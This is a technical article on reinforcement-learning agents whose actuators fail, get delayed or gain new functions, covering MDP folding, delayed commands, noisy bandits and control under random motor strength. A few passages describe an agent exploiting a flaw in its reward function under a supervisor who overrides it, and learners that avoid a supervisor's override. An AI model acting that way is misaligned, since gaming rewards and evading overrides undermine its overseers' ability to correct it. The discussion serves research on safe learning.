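# Action-space changes and unreliable actuators in reinforcement-learning agents

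## Commanded actions, executed actions and the ways they come to differ

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Textbook treatments mostly assume that the agent's chosen action is carried out exactly. In a working system, the action has to go through an intermediary, such as a motor, a radio link, a safety program or a piece of software that a language model can call. Research on unreliable actuators (devices that turn commands into physical effects) and on action-space changes studies how an agent learns and behaves when that intermediary becomes noisy or weak, or when it loses or gains functions.

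A delivery robot has two driven wheels. Its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, sends a speed to each motor ten times a second, and equal speeds move the robot straight ahead. Over some weeks the left motor wears until it delivers only 60 per cent of the requested speed. The policy still sends (1, 1), but the wheels turn at (0.6, 1) and the robot curves left. A technician then bolts a gripper to the front without repairing the motor. The robot could now pick up parcels, but its policy has no command for closing a gripper and was trained without one.

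The *commanded action*, (1, 1), is what the policy selects. The *executed action*, (0.6, 1), is what takes effect in the environment. The *action channel* is everything between the two, and the *action set* consists of the actions available to the agent at a given time. Motor wear changed the channel but not the action set, which grew when the gripper was added.

Where the executed action begins is a matter of definition. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish several stages in the control of a robot hand with 16 joints. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint, and software adds a fraction of that number to the joint's previous target position to get a nominal target. The command channel then passes on a delivered target, a low-level controller moves the joint, and a sensor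 measures the joint's position. The faults they study occur only between the nominal and the delivered target. A motor that received the right target but was too weak to reach it would fall outside their fault set, although most people would call the hand broken. They state that the injected faults approximate command errors and exclude physical motor failures.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

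- a set of states $S$ (for the robot, its position, heading and battery charge);
- an action set $A$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and an action $a$;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$, which attaches a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

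"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ of future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent that knows the action values of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

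The letter $a$ stands for both the action the policy selects and the action that changes the state. These are the same for an intact robot, but they differ for the robot with the worn motor, and the model doesn't represent that difference separately. It does represent *environmental noise*, the randomness in the next state that remains once the executed action is fixed, such as a wheel slipping on wet tiles.

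Several papers give the gap between commanded and executed actions its own notation. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of robustness in reinforcement learning, represents the executed action as $\tilde{a} = \nu(\pi(s))$, where $\nu$ is whatever the channel does to the policy's choice, and treats uncertainty about $\tilde{a}$ separately from uncertainty about transitions. It lists actuator noise, limited power and outright failure as causes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines a modified-action MDP, which adds to the MDP a rule that turns the agent's whole policy into executed actions. The causes it considers extend beyond hardware. A supervisor may interrupt the agent, a constraint may forbid certain moves, or engineers may introduce errors when they compress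 a policy to fit a small chip.

Adding or removing actions is also hard to represent in a Markov decision process (MDP). *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis by Miles (2021), lists the conditions under which reinforcement learning is "fully applicable", and one of them is that nothing modifies, adds to or removes the agent's actuators. By "fully applicable" he means that simulations will be accurate and proofs of convergence valid, so a learner may still perform adequately when the conditions are not met, but without those guarantees. His example is a robot that picks up a hammer. An MDP can represent this only by moving the robot to a separate region of the state space where the hammering command, which previously had no effect, now has one. Miles objects that the action is new and that the state space should not have changed. The representation is mathematically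 valid, but it requires the designer to have listed the hammer in advance, which nobody had done for the gripper.

### Two ways of learning action values

An agent that does not know the transition function has to estimate action values from experience. Q-learning and Sarsa are the two standard ways of doing it one step at a time. Suppose that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Each method then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards a new target, by a fraction $\alpha$, the step size:

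$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ only in the middle term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action $b$ available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the value of $a'$, the action the agent does take next, and is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

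A random exploratory action can make Q-learning and Sarsa update the same estimate in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, the old estimate is 4, the reward is 0, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the next state, one action is worth 10 and another 2, and the agent explores at random and takes the second. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, so its target is 9 and its estimate rises to 6.5. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, so its target is 1.8 and its estimate falls to 2.9.

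*Off-policy* learning, such as Q-learning, estimates the value of a policy other than the one generating the data, typically the greedy policy that always takes the highest-valued action. *On-policy* learning, such as Sarsa, estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its mistakes and exploratory steps. *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, argues that ignoring what the agent actually does is dangerous when there are large penalties. In the classic demonstration, an agent walks along a cliff on a grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for falling off, and moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning settles on the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and the agent's random moves occasionally send it over. Sarsa settles on a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward while it learns. If the random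 moves are gradually phased out, both methods converge on the route along the edge.

Random exploratory moves already make the agent's actions differ from those its greedy policy would choose. If the deviations come instead from a motor that misfires one time in ten, the $a'$ in Sarsa's update becomes ambiguous, since it could be the next commanded action or the next executed one. Langlois and Everitt show that which one the update uses can change how the agent behaves.

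### What the agent can see of its own channel

The robot's camera image doesn't show that a motor is worn. When part of the state that matters is hidden, the problem is one of *partial observability*, and the standard model is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) helped bring this model into artificial intelligence from operations research. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each hidden state. To choose well, the agent now needs its history of observations and actions, or a summary of that history, rather than its latest observation alone. The ideal summary is a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state.

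Suppose one robot in ten has a worn left motor. A worn robot drifts left on 80 per cent of its straight-ahead commands, and a healthy one drifts left on 20 per cent of them because the floors are uneven. These figures are again invented, and they treat each drift as independent of the last. After one drift to the left, the probability that the motor is worn is 31 per cent, which is weak grounds for acting. After three in a row, it is 88 per cent.

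Methods for handling real faults also need a history of observations. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains its fault detector on a window of past observations, because a single measurement does not always reveal an actuator failure. Deng and colleagues likewise describe their robot hand as partially observable, because the controller is never told which joint has failed, how, or when. They therefore give it the difference between each joint's nominal target and its measured position at every step.

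Whether an agent can observe a change in how its actions are executed usually depends on its sensors, so two robots with the same fault may face quite different problems, and better sensors make the problem easier. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the policy is given the jammed control surface and its angle, which a diagnostic module could identify by comparing commanded positions with measured ones. The paper allows that an estimator could instead infer the fault from the aircraft's recent states and commands. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the effect of observability by comparing two robot controllers that differ only in whether they receive the commanded and realised motion of the previous action.

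### Kinds of change

The table sorts channel changes by what they would do to the delivery robot. The entries describe typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| Change | In the delivery robot | Momentary or lasting | What the agent can observe | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random misfire | Now and then "forward" produces no movement, or too little | Each misfire is momentary; the tendency may last | The shortfall, if wheel sensors report it; otherwise it resembles a slippery floor | Loose contact, dropped message, sticky motor |
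| Loss of strength | The left wheel turns at 60 per cent of the commanded speed | Lasting, and often worsening | Seldom directly; a repeated gap between command and motion gives it away | Wear, heat, low battery |
| Changed meaning of a command | "Left" now turns the robot right, or every turn comes out five degrees too wide | Lasting, until someone recalibrates | Plain after a few trials, if the robot measures its motion | Crossed wires, drifting calibration, a software update |
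| Delay | Each command takes effect three steps late | Either: congestion passes, a slow processor stays | Hard to spot, because the effect turns up under a later command | Network traffic, computing load |
| Override by another party | A safety program turns "forward" into "halt" near the stairs | Each override is momentary; the rule behind it may stand for years | Fully, if the system reports the executed action; otherwise it looks like a misfire | A supervisor, a safety program, an attacker |
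| Lost action | The left wheel seizes and no command turns it | Usually lasting | Often only by trying the command | Breakage, removal of a part, withdrawn permission |
| New action | The gripper can close | Lasting, until someone removes it | Someone has to make the command available; trials reveal its effects | An engineer or owner, occasionally the agent itself |

An actuator may execute only part of a commanded action. *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (2024) uses motors with a dead zone, a stretch of commanded movement that produces no motion, and its size varies. The paper's simulations reproduced this by shrinking each action by a random amount, scaled from zero to three times the level in the real apparatus. Agents still learned at every level. For the easier of two goals, noise at the real level barely changed the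 learning curve, while double and triple noise visibly worsened it. This is mildly reassuring about momentary faults in one laboratory task, but we can infer little from it about lasting faults.

According to *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), most fault-tolerant controllers treat a joint as working or failed, or sort its faults into a few fixed types, even though a real joint often keeps moving with less torque, a slower response or intermittent effect. The paper instead gives each joint a continuous score for its remaining capacity.

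Research groups may use similar labels for different faults, including loss of strength. *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies four-legged robots that also handle objects, multiplies a weakened joint's torque by a coefficient between 0 and 1. A leg with a tenth of its torque may never lift. In the "reduced command gain" fault used by Deng and colleagues, the joint instead receives a fraction of each change in target position. If that fraction is one half, the delivered target covers half the remaining distance at every step, so a joint with a steady target reaches it after a short delay. This fault behaves more like a slow response than a loss of strength.

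Locked-joint faults vary as much between papers. Deng and colleagues freeze the joint's target at its position when the fault began, and release it after a set time. *FT-WBC* confines the commanded position to within 0.05 radians (about three degrees) of a fixed angle. In the aircraft study, a jammed rudder or aileron can stick anywhere in its range and keeps deflecting the air, so the pilot program loses an action and the aircraft is pushed steadily off course. A controller that copes with one of these faults may not cope with the others, and percentages from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

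Research on these changes addresses three questions. The first is whether they differ in kind from environmental noise. A worn motor and a wet floor both alter where the robot ends up after a given command, and perhaps the transition function can account for either. The second is why ordinary learners mishandle these changes, sometimes by avoiding a supervisor's override and sometimes by continuing as though a damaged motor were sound. The third is what can be done about them. A solution might involve choosing one cautious policy in advance or adapting the policy as evidence about the motor comes in, though neither approach alone teaches the robot to use its gripper.

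## Is a change in the actuators just a change in the environment?

If all that matters is how commands lead to next states, a designer could treat the delivery robot's worn motor as part of the environment, like a wet floor, and keep using an ordinary MDP. This argument is correct given its premises, but there is disagreement about how often they hold and what the designer gives up even when they do.

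### The folding argument

Let $N(a' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the channel carries out command $a$ in state $s$ as action $a'$. (In the Sarsa update $a'$ stood for the agent's next action; here it stands for the executed one.) Averaging over the executed actions gives the probability of each next state after a command:

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} N(a' \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a')$$

For each state and command, $P'$ is a weighted average of probability distributions, so it is also a probability distribution. Rewards average in the same way. Suppose the channel turns "forward" into "halt" one time in ten, and an executed forward move reaches the next tile 95 per cent of the time because the floor is a little slippery. The command "forward" then reaches the next tile with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

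The result is an MDP whose actions are commands, and every theorem about MDPs applies to it. Some policy that looks only at the present state is optimal, and Q-learning will find it under its usual conditions without any representation of the motor. This move, folding the channel into the environment, needs four premises:

- what the channel does depends only on the present state and the command;
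- any lasting fault either never changes or is part of the state that the agent observes;
- the learner's data record commands;
- the set of commands is fixed.

### Delayed and lost commands

Delay breaks the assumption that the present state and command settle what happens next. If each command takes effect three steps late, the robot's next move depends on what the policy sent three steps ago. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, prove that the process is then no longer Markov in the original states. The standard repair is to add the pending commands to the state. With a delay of $m$ steps, the enlarged state is

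$$x_t = (s_t,\, a_{t-m},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1})$$

and the problem is an ordinary MDP again. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this result for delayed actions to 1987. Standard algorithms can then run without modification, as *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) points out.

Enlarging the state in this way increases the number of states from $|S|$ to $|S||A|^m$. With a hundred original states and four commands, there are 6,400 enlarged states at a delay of three steps and about 105 million at a delay of ten. Learning can become less efficient as the history lengthens, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026).

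Derman and colleagues avoid the enlarged table with an algorithm called Delayed-Q. It runs the pending commands one by one through a learned model of the environment to predict the state in which the new command will take effect, then picks the action that suits that state. In 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps, it beat both a learner that ignored the delay and one that used the enlarged state.

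No such method can recover all the reward lost to a delay, because the future is partly random. In one of their examples, the environment flips between two states with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the agent does, and a different action is rewarded in each state. The best policy that does not vary with time earns a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+(2p-1)^m)$ of what it would earn without delay. With $p = 0.9$ and a delay of three steps, that is 76 per cent.

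Adding the pending commands to the state also requires the agent to know which commands are pending. Network delays vary, so *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) puts the delays into the state, along with a buffer of recent commands. But when an agent sends a command, it usually can't know how long the command will take to arrive. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) therefore model the problem as a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the set of messages still in transit.

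A designer can restore an ordinary MDP by holding every command in a buffer until the longest possible delay has passed, but this delays every command as long as the slowest one. Wikman and colleagues instead have the agent send a table of actions, with one row for each possible arrival time and extra columns in case the next message fails to arrive. A device at the robot's end picks the row that matches the actual delay. On simulated walking and running tasks, their method earned higher average returns than the methods it was compared with on all but one benchmark.

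Lost messages cause a related problem if the machine keeps following the last command it received. Karakas, Hanna and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* They use a multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and several options ("arms") whose average rewards the learner doesn't know. The learner sends its choice to a device, and each message is lost with probability $\epsilon$. When a message is lost, the device pulls the last arm it received. A learner that attributes each reward to the command it just sent may therefore credit a poor arm with rewards from a better arm that the device is still pulling. Karakas and colleagues report that algorithms that ignore lost messages can keep losing reward at a steady rate indefinitely.

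The paper proves that telling the learner which messages got through doesn't change how the worst-case shortfall grows, up to logarithmic factors. This feedback does allow a simpler method, which repeats each command until one copy arrives and doesn't need to know $\epsilon$ in advance. But a bandit has only one state, and the feedback might be more useful to a robot that can drive off a ledge while its messages go missing.

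### Changes that depend on the whole policy

Delay and loss make the executed action depend on the past, and adding some of the past to the state solves this problem. Langlois and Everitt describe changes that adding history to the state cannot handle, because the executed action depends on what the policy would do in other circumstances.

In a mild version from one of their counterexamples, the channel replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. If the policy picks it 99 per cent of the time, the channel doesn't interfere. The command "3" alone therefore doesn't determine what happens, so no function $N(a' \mid s,a)$ describes the channel. A designer could still include this case in the environment by treating the policy's whole probability distribution in the present state as the command.

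Their supervised-agent environment is harder. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. Either way, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function, and exploiting earns one point more. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which loses three points. The command "exploit", given in the same real state, can therefore earn three points under one policy and lose three under another, depending on what each policy would do in a simulated state that the agent may never visit.

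Langlois and Everitt conclude that state transitions can represent a modification only if it is a function of what the policy does in the current state. A designer could get around this limit by treating the choice of an entire policy as a single action, but that would discard what made the MDP useful. With 100 states and four actions, there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$, to choose from.

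The difficulty also arises without a supervisor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Bell and colleagues on environments whose rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy. There, agents that learn action values can settle only on a policy that still looks best after the environment has responded to it, and they may never reach the optimal policy.

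### Hidden faults and what the data record

A motor that always delivers 60 per cent of the requested speed causes no trouble for folding, because $N$ never changes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) states the general requirement that the sets and functions defining an MDP stay the same over time.

Suppose instead that a loose connector swaps the robot's left and right turns on half of its working days, and stays as it is until the next morning. Folding this fault into the transition function over many days produces a command "left" that turns the robot left half the time, which isn't true on any actual day. A policy based on that function would treat the direction of every turn as random, even though one trial turn each morning would show whether the commands were swapped. If the robot has a sensor on the connector, the designer can add its reading to the state, and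 folding works again with twice as many states. Otherwise the problem is partially observable, and the policy needs to remember the result of the trial turn. A cleaner who waxed the floor on random nights would create much the same difficulty, so hidden faults alone are a poor reason for treating actuators as special.

Folding can also fail if the log records executed actions instead of commands, as it does when the data come from sensors on the robot's wheels. A learner trained on that log estimates $P$, the effect of the moves the wheels actually made, and a plan based on $P$ doesn't allow for misfires. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the action before the channel modifies it makes the modification part of the dynamics. If the log switches from commands to executed actions halfway through, perhaps because someone added the wheel sensors then, a learner trained on all of it estimates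 neither $P$ nor $P'$.

Command data can show which command is best without showing which physical action is best. *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit problem in which the link garbles messages rather than losing them. If the vector $\mu$ lists the arms' true average payoffs and the matrix $W$ holds the link's error probabilities, the learner sees the averages $\tilde{\mu} = W\mu$. This is the folding formula with $W$ in place of $N$.

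In the paper's running example, each arm number arrives either intact or, with probability $\varepsilon$, as the next number up, with the highest number wrapping round to the lowest. Suppose there are six arms, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the average reward is 0.8 for even-numbered arms and 0.2 for odd ones. Every command then gives an average reward of 0.5. This would also be true if the two rewards were swapped, so the learner cannot identify the better arms from any amount of data. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the learner can identify them if it knows $W$, but the paper's basic method needs on the order of 25 times as many trials as it would over a clean link. If the receiving device can decode, sending each arm number as a two-symbol code limits the number of trials to twice that needed over a clean link, whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

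The missing information would be very useful to someone who plans to repair the garbled link next week, but not to someone who will always act through it, because for that person all six commands are equally good.

### A slippery floor and a faulty wheel

Suppose all four premises hold. One robot works in a room where the floor makes 20 per cent of its moves fail. Another works in a room with a perfect floor, but its wheel misses 20 per cent of commands. In both cases a failed move leaves the robot where it was, so $P'$ is the same. Someone who saw only commands and positions couldn't tell which robot had the bad wheel, no matter how many moves they studied. As long as each robot stays in its room, the cause of the failures doesn't matter for choosing commands.

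Whether the fault is in the wheel or the floor starts to matter when the robots change rooms, because a faulty wheel goes with the robot. If the new room's floor is known to be sound, a robot with a good wheel is certain to make ten moves there without a failure. A robot with the faulty wheel, which succeeds on each move with probability 0.8, has about an 11 per cent chance of doing so. Starting from even odds, ten clean moves bring the probability of a faulty wheel down to about 10 per cent, and twenty bring it down to about 1 per cent. A single failure would prove the wheel faulty. If nobody knows the state of the new floor, the evidence is weaker and the robot may have to visit several rooms. Sending a second robot into the first room or putting a sensor on the wheel would also help.

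The folding argument concerns one MDP at a time. A change of rooms involves two, so the argument doesn't show how much of what the robot learned in the first room still holds in the second.

The difference can be large. Say the robot's map has 100 states and four actions, and the robot has already learned all 400 transition distributions with a healthy wheel. The wheel then begins to miss 20 per cent of commands. A learner that takes this for a general change in the environment has 400 distributions to relearn. If it tries each action 50 times in each state, it makes 20,000 moves and ends with estimates of each failure rate that are typically off by about six percentage points. A learner that attributes the change to the wheel can write

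$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = (1-f)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + f \cdot \mathbf{1}[s'=s]$$

where $f$ is the failure rate and the last term equals 1 if the robot stays where it was and 0 otherwise. It has one number to estimate. Fifty moves, made anywhere that a successful move would show, give it the same precision as the other learner gets from 20,000. Those 20,000 moves would pin $f$ down to about a third of a percentage point.

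This saving requires that the robot already know $P$ and that the failure rate be the same everywhere. If the wheel fails more often on carpet or with a heavy parcel aboard, a single average rate will be too high in some conditions and too low in others. The robot would then need a separate rate for each condition, though probably still far fewer than 400.

A defender of folding could fairly reply that the designer can add a hidden variable called "wheel condition" to the environment and let it affect all 400 distributions at once. The environment has other shared causes too. A cleaner who waxes the whole building also changes all the distributions, and one number can represent that change. On this view, the saving comes from knowing which parts of the transition function change together, and the label "actuator" merely helps the designer find them.

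### Where to draw the boundary

Work on the theory of value functions largely supports that reply. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts from a game-playing program that shrinks the screen image before evaluating it. The shrinking step could count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the optimal action values generally differ between the two descriptions. A faulty channel is a similar intermediate step on the action side. If a robot gets a reward of 10 for pressing a button, and the channel drops 20 per cent of its commands, the value of pressing is 8 when actions are defined as commands and 10 when they are defined as executed actions. A policy that always commands a press gets an average reward of 8 under either description.

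This matches Jiang's general finding that the optimal policy, the optimal action values and the Bellman error all depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment, while the expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting states does not. The Bellman error measures how far a set of estimated values is from satisfying the equation behind the Q-learning update.

Jiang uses a very simple problem to show that theoretical guarantees can also depend on the boundary. There are two equally likely situations and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can represent only a single estimate, 0.5 for both. If one describes the problem as having two states, the estimate is wrong in each, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the return is at least −0.5. If one describes it as a single state with a random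 reward, the estimate is exactly right, and the same theorem guarantees at least 0.5. The learner behaves the same way in both cases because it has only one action.

Many algorithms perform the same computations wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, once the designer has fixed what they can represent. For these algorithms, declaring the wheel part of the agent doesn't by itself improve learning. The robot that estimated one failure rate learned faster because its designer had tied 400 distributions to one number, which would have worked equally well with the wheel classed as part of the environment. Folding the wheel into the environment can still slow learning if the designer then gives the learner an unstructured table, because the table doesn't tie the distributions together.

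Some boundaries are plainly bad. At an extreme that Jiang calls "boundary 0", one draws every random outcome in advance and stores it in a hidden part of the state. This settles every future misfire of the wheel and every slip on the floor from the start, so the environment is deterministic and there is no longer a distinction between actuator faults and environmental noise. But the optimal policy for this boundary relies on knowing in advance which commands will fail, so no real robot could follow it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) builds on Jiang's work and argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. If so, the question of which side of the boundary the wheel is really on may have no answer, and the designer does better to ask which description helps the robot learn.

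### Commands nobody planned for

Folding handles the loss of a command easily. When the left wheel seizes, its command stays in the set and $N$ turns it into "no movement". A new command is harder to handle, because a policy built without an output for closing the gripper can't issue that command.

The usual reply is that the action set of an MDP may depend on the state, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* allows. "Holding a hammer" becomes part of the state, and the agent can hammer only in states where it is holding one. Miles objects to this, and he makes the same complaint about sensors. To model a robot that picks up a camera, the designer moves the robot to another "layer" of the state space, where every action works as before and only the observations are richer. He calls this "ontologically problematic" because the robot enters an entirely separate set of states even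 though its movements have not changed.

The objection seems weak as a claim about what a state is, but it is much stronger as a claim about learning. A state in an MDP is whatever information predicts what comes next, and whether the robot is holding a hammer clearly helps predict that. But adding one hammer turns 100 states into 200, and adding ten detachable tools turns 100 into 102,400. A learner that treats all these states as unrelated must learn separately, for each combination of tools, that the corridor leads to the kitchen. The designer can avoid most of this by splitting the state into a location and a list of tools, and specifying that the tools don't affect where the corridor leads. This is the same remedy as the shared failure rate.

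Treating a change in the actuators as a change in the environment doesn't help when an agent gains a tool that wasn't in its original action set. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines both agent and environment relative to an interface, a set of actions and a set of observations. An agent is a function from the history so far to probabilities over those actions. If someone adds an action, the old function assigns it no probability, and strictly speaking both the agent and the environment need new definitions. Miles responds with a model in which an agent's actuators are part of its description and the environment can rewrite them.

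An easier precaution is to use low-level commands as the actions from the beginning. If the policy sets the voltage on eight ports and two of them are spare, then plugging a gripper into a spare port changes only what an existing command does, and the folding argument applies again. The robot would still have to discover that the port now works, which is difficult because a policy that has sent signals to a dead port for months without effect has probably stopped sending them.

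## How an unreliable actuator changes the best course of action

If a faulty motor is treated as part of the environment, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP, but the best policy may differ from the best policy for a working motor. The difference is usually hard to calculate, but for one family of problems in control theory it can be worked out exactly, sometimes in a few lines.

Suppose that the delivery robot balances upright on its two wheels, and let $x$ be its lean in degrees. At each step the lean changes according to

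$$x' = a x + b u + w$$

Here $a$ is a fixed number describing the robot, no longer an action. With $a = 1.2$, the lean grows by 20 per cent per step if nothing corrects it. The command $u$ is the correction the policy outputs, $b$ is the share of it that the motors deliver (1 for fully working motors), and $w$ is a random disturbance, such as a bump in the floor, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The equation is reasonable only for small leans.

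The aim is to keep the average of $x^2$ low, sometimes with a penalty of $r u^2$ for each command. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. Its solution has the form $u = -kx$, where the gain $k$ sets how strongly the robot reacts to a given lean.

### Bumps in the floor

With sound motors and free commands ($r = 0$), the expected squared lean after a command is

$$E[x'^2] = (ax + u)^2 + \sigma^2$$

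No command can change $\sigma^2$, so the best command makes the bracket zero. That gives $u = -ax$, a gain of 1.2, whether the floor is smooth or rough. Doubling the variance of the bumps doubles the long-run cost but doesn't change what the robot should do. Penalizing commands lowers the best gain, to 0.79 when $r = 1$, but the gain still doesn't depend on $\sigma^2$.

This property, called *certainty equivalence*, means that the best action is the one that would be best if every random quantity were replaced by its average. A designer can therefore often ignore environmental noise when choosing a gain.

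### Motors of varying strength

Now let $b$ vary at random, with mean 1 and variance $v$, taking a new value at every step after the policy has sent its command. On average the motors are as strong as before. The expected squared lean becomes

$$E[x'^2] = (ax + u)^2 + v u^2 + \sigma^2$$

The middle term is new. It grows with the square of the command, so a robot that pushes harder also adds more randomness to its own lean. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best gain, and substituting it back gives the factor by which the squared lean grows on average from one step to the next, leaving aside new bumps:

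$$k = \frac{a}{1+v} \qquad\qquad \text{growth factor} = \frac{a^2 v}{1+v}$$

If the growth factor is below 1, the mean square lean settles at $\sigma^2$ divided by one minus that factor. The table compares this gain with the certainty-equivalent gain of 1.2, which is calculated as if there were no variation.

| Variance of motor strength, $v$ | Best gain | Growth factor | Long-run mean square lean | The same with the gain left at 1.2 |
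|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.9 $\sigma^2$ | 3.6 $\sigma^2$ |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 3.6 $\sigma^2$ | no limit |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 25 $\sigma^2$ | no limit |
| 2.27 | 0.37 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

At $v = 1$ the certainty-equivalent robot's squared lean grows by 44 per cent per step, just as it would if the robot sent no commands. Halving the gain to 0.6 keeps the robot under control.

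Once $v$ reaches $1/(a^2 - 1)$, about 2.27, no controller can keep the mean squared lean bounded, whatever its rule or memory. This is because, for any command the robot picks, the expected squared lean at the next step is at least the growth factor times the current squared lean, plus $\sigma^2$.

*The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977) named this kind of limit. It uses a scalar linear-quadratic example like this one to show that the infinite-horizon problem has no solution if the uncertainty in the parameters exceeds a calculable threshold. Above the threshold, an optimal plan for the next ten steps may still exist, but the cost keeps growing as the horizon lengthens. The principle also covers a randomly varying growth rate $a$. If $a$ has variance $v_a$ and varies independently of $b$, the growth factor becomes $v_a + a^2 v/(1+v)$. With $v_a = 0.3$, the robot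 could tolerate a variance in motor strength of only 0.95. *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle* (Ku and Athans, 1977) extends the analysis to several variables.

A variance of 2.27 is very large for a motor. If the strength were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the variance would be only one third, so the balancing robot is unlikely to cross the threshold. But the threshold falls quickly as the system becomes less stable. If the lean doubled at every step, a variance of one third would be too much.

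Only the mean and variance of $b$ enter these formulas. *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (Gattami, 2014) proves a related result for random factors that multiply the state instead of the command. The best controller in that setting depends on the noise only through its second moments.

The same algebra appears when the fault is in the sensor. *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control* (Ding, Peres and colleagues, 2016) studies a controller with perfect actuators that sees the state multiplied by a random factor. The best linear rule has the same gain, $a/(1+v)$, and the same threshold. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, that threshold is a growth rate of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, but the paper constructs a nonlinear rule with one step of memory that works at a rate 0.0016 higher. No such improvement is possible for the noisy motor, because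 the robot's lean is already measured exactly and past readings add no information.

All of this assumes that the strength is redrawn at every step. Suppose that $b$ is either 0 or 2 with equal odds, so that $v = 1$. If it is redrawn at each step, the growth factor is a manageable 0.72. If it is drawn once and then stays fixed, half of all robots have permanently dead motors, and no gain can control them. The other half have motors twice as strong as expected, and could be controlled well once someone inferred this from the robot's movements. *LQR for Systems with Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainties* (Cui and Braatz, 2026) treats fixed but unknown parameters as a separate problem and gives a gradient-based method for choosing the controller.

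### Commands that vanish

A radio link to the motors fails differently. Each command arrives intact with probability $p$, and otherwise the motors do nothing, so $b$ is either 1 or 0. If losses are independent, the expected squared lean is

$$E[x'^2] = p\,(ax + u)^2 + (1-p)\,a^2x^2 + \sigma^2$$

The command only appears in the first term, which is again zero at $u = -ax$. The best gain is therefore 1.2 however poor the link is, as long as some commands get through. The growth factor is $a^2(1-p)$, and it is below 1 only if

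$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

which is about 0.31 for this robot.

A lost command has no effect whatever its size, so the robot can choose each command as if it will arrive. The effect of a command that arrives is predictable, so there is no reason to make it smaller. When the actuator's strength varies instead, a command may push too hard or too little, and the error is proportional to the size of the command. The robot therefore does better with a smaller command, which corrects less of the lean on average but overshoots less badly.

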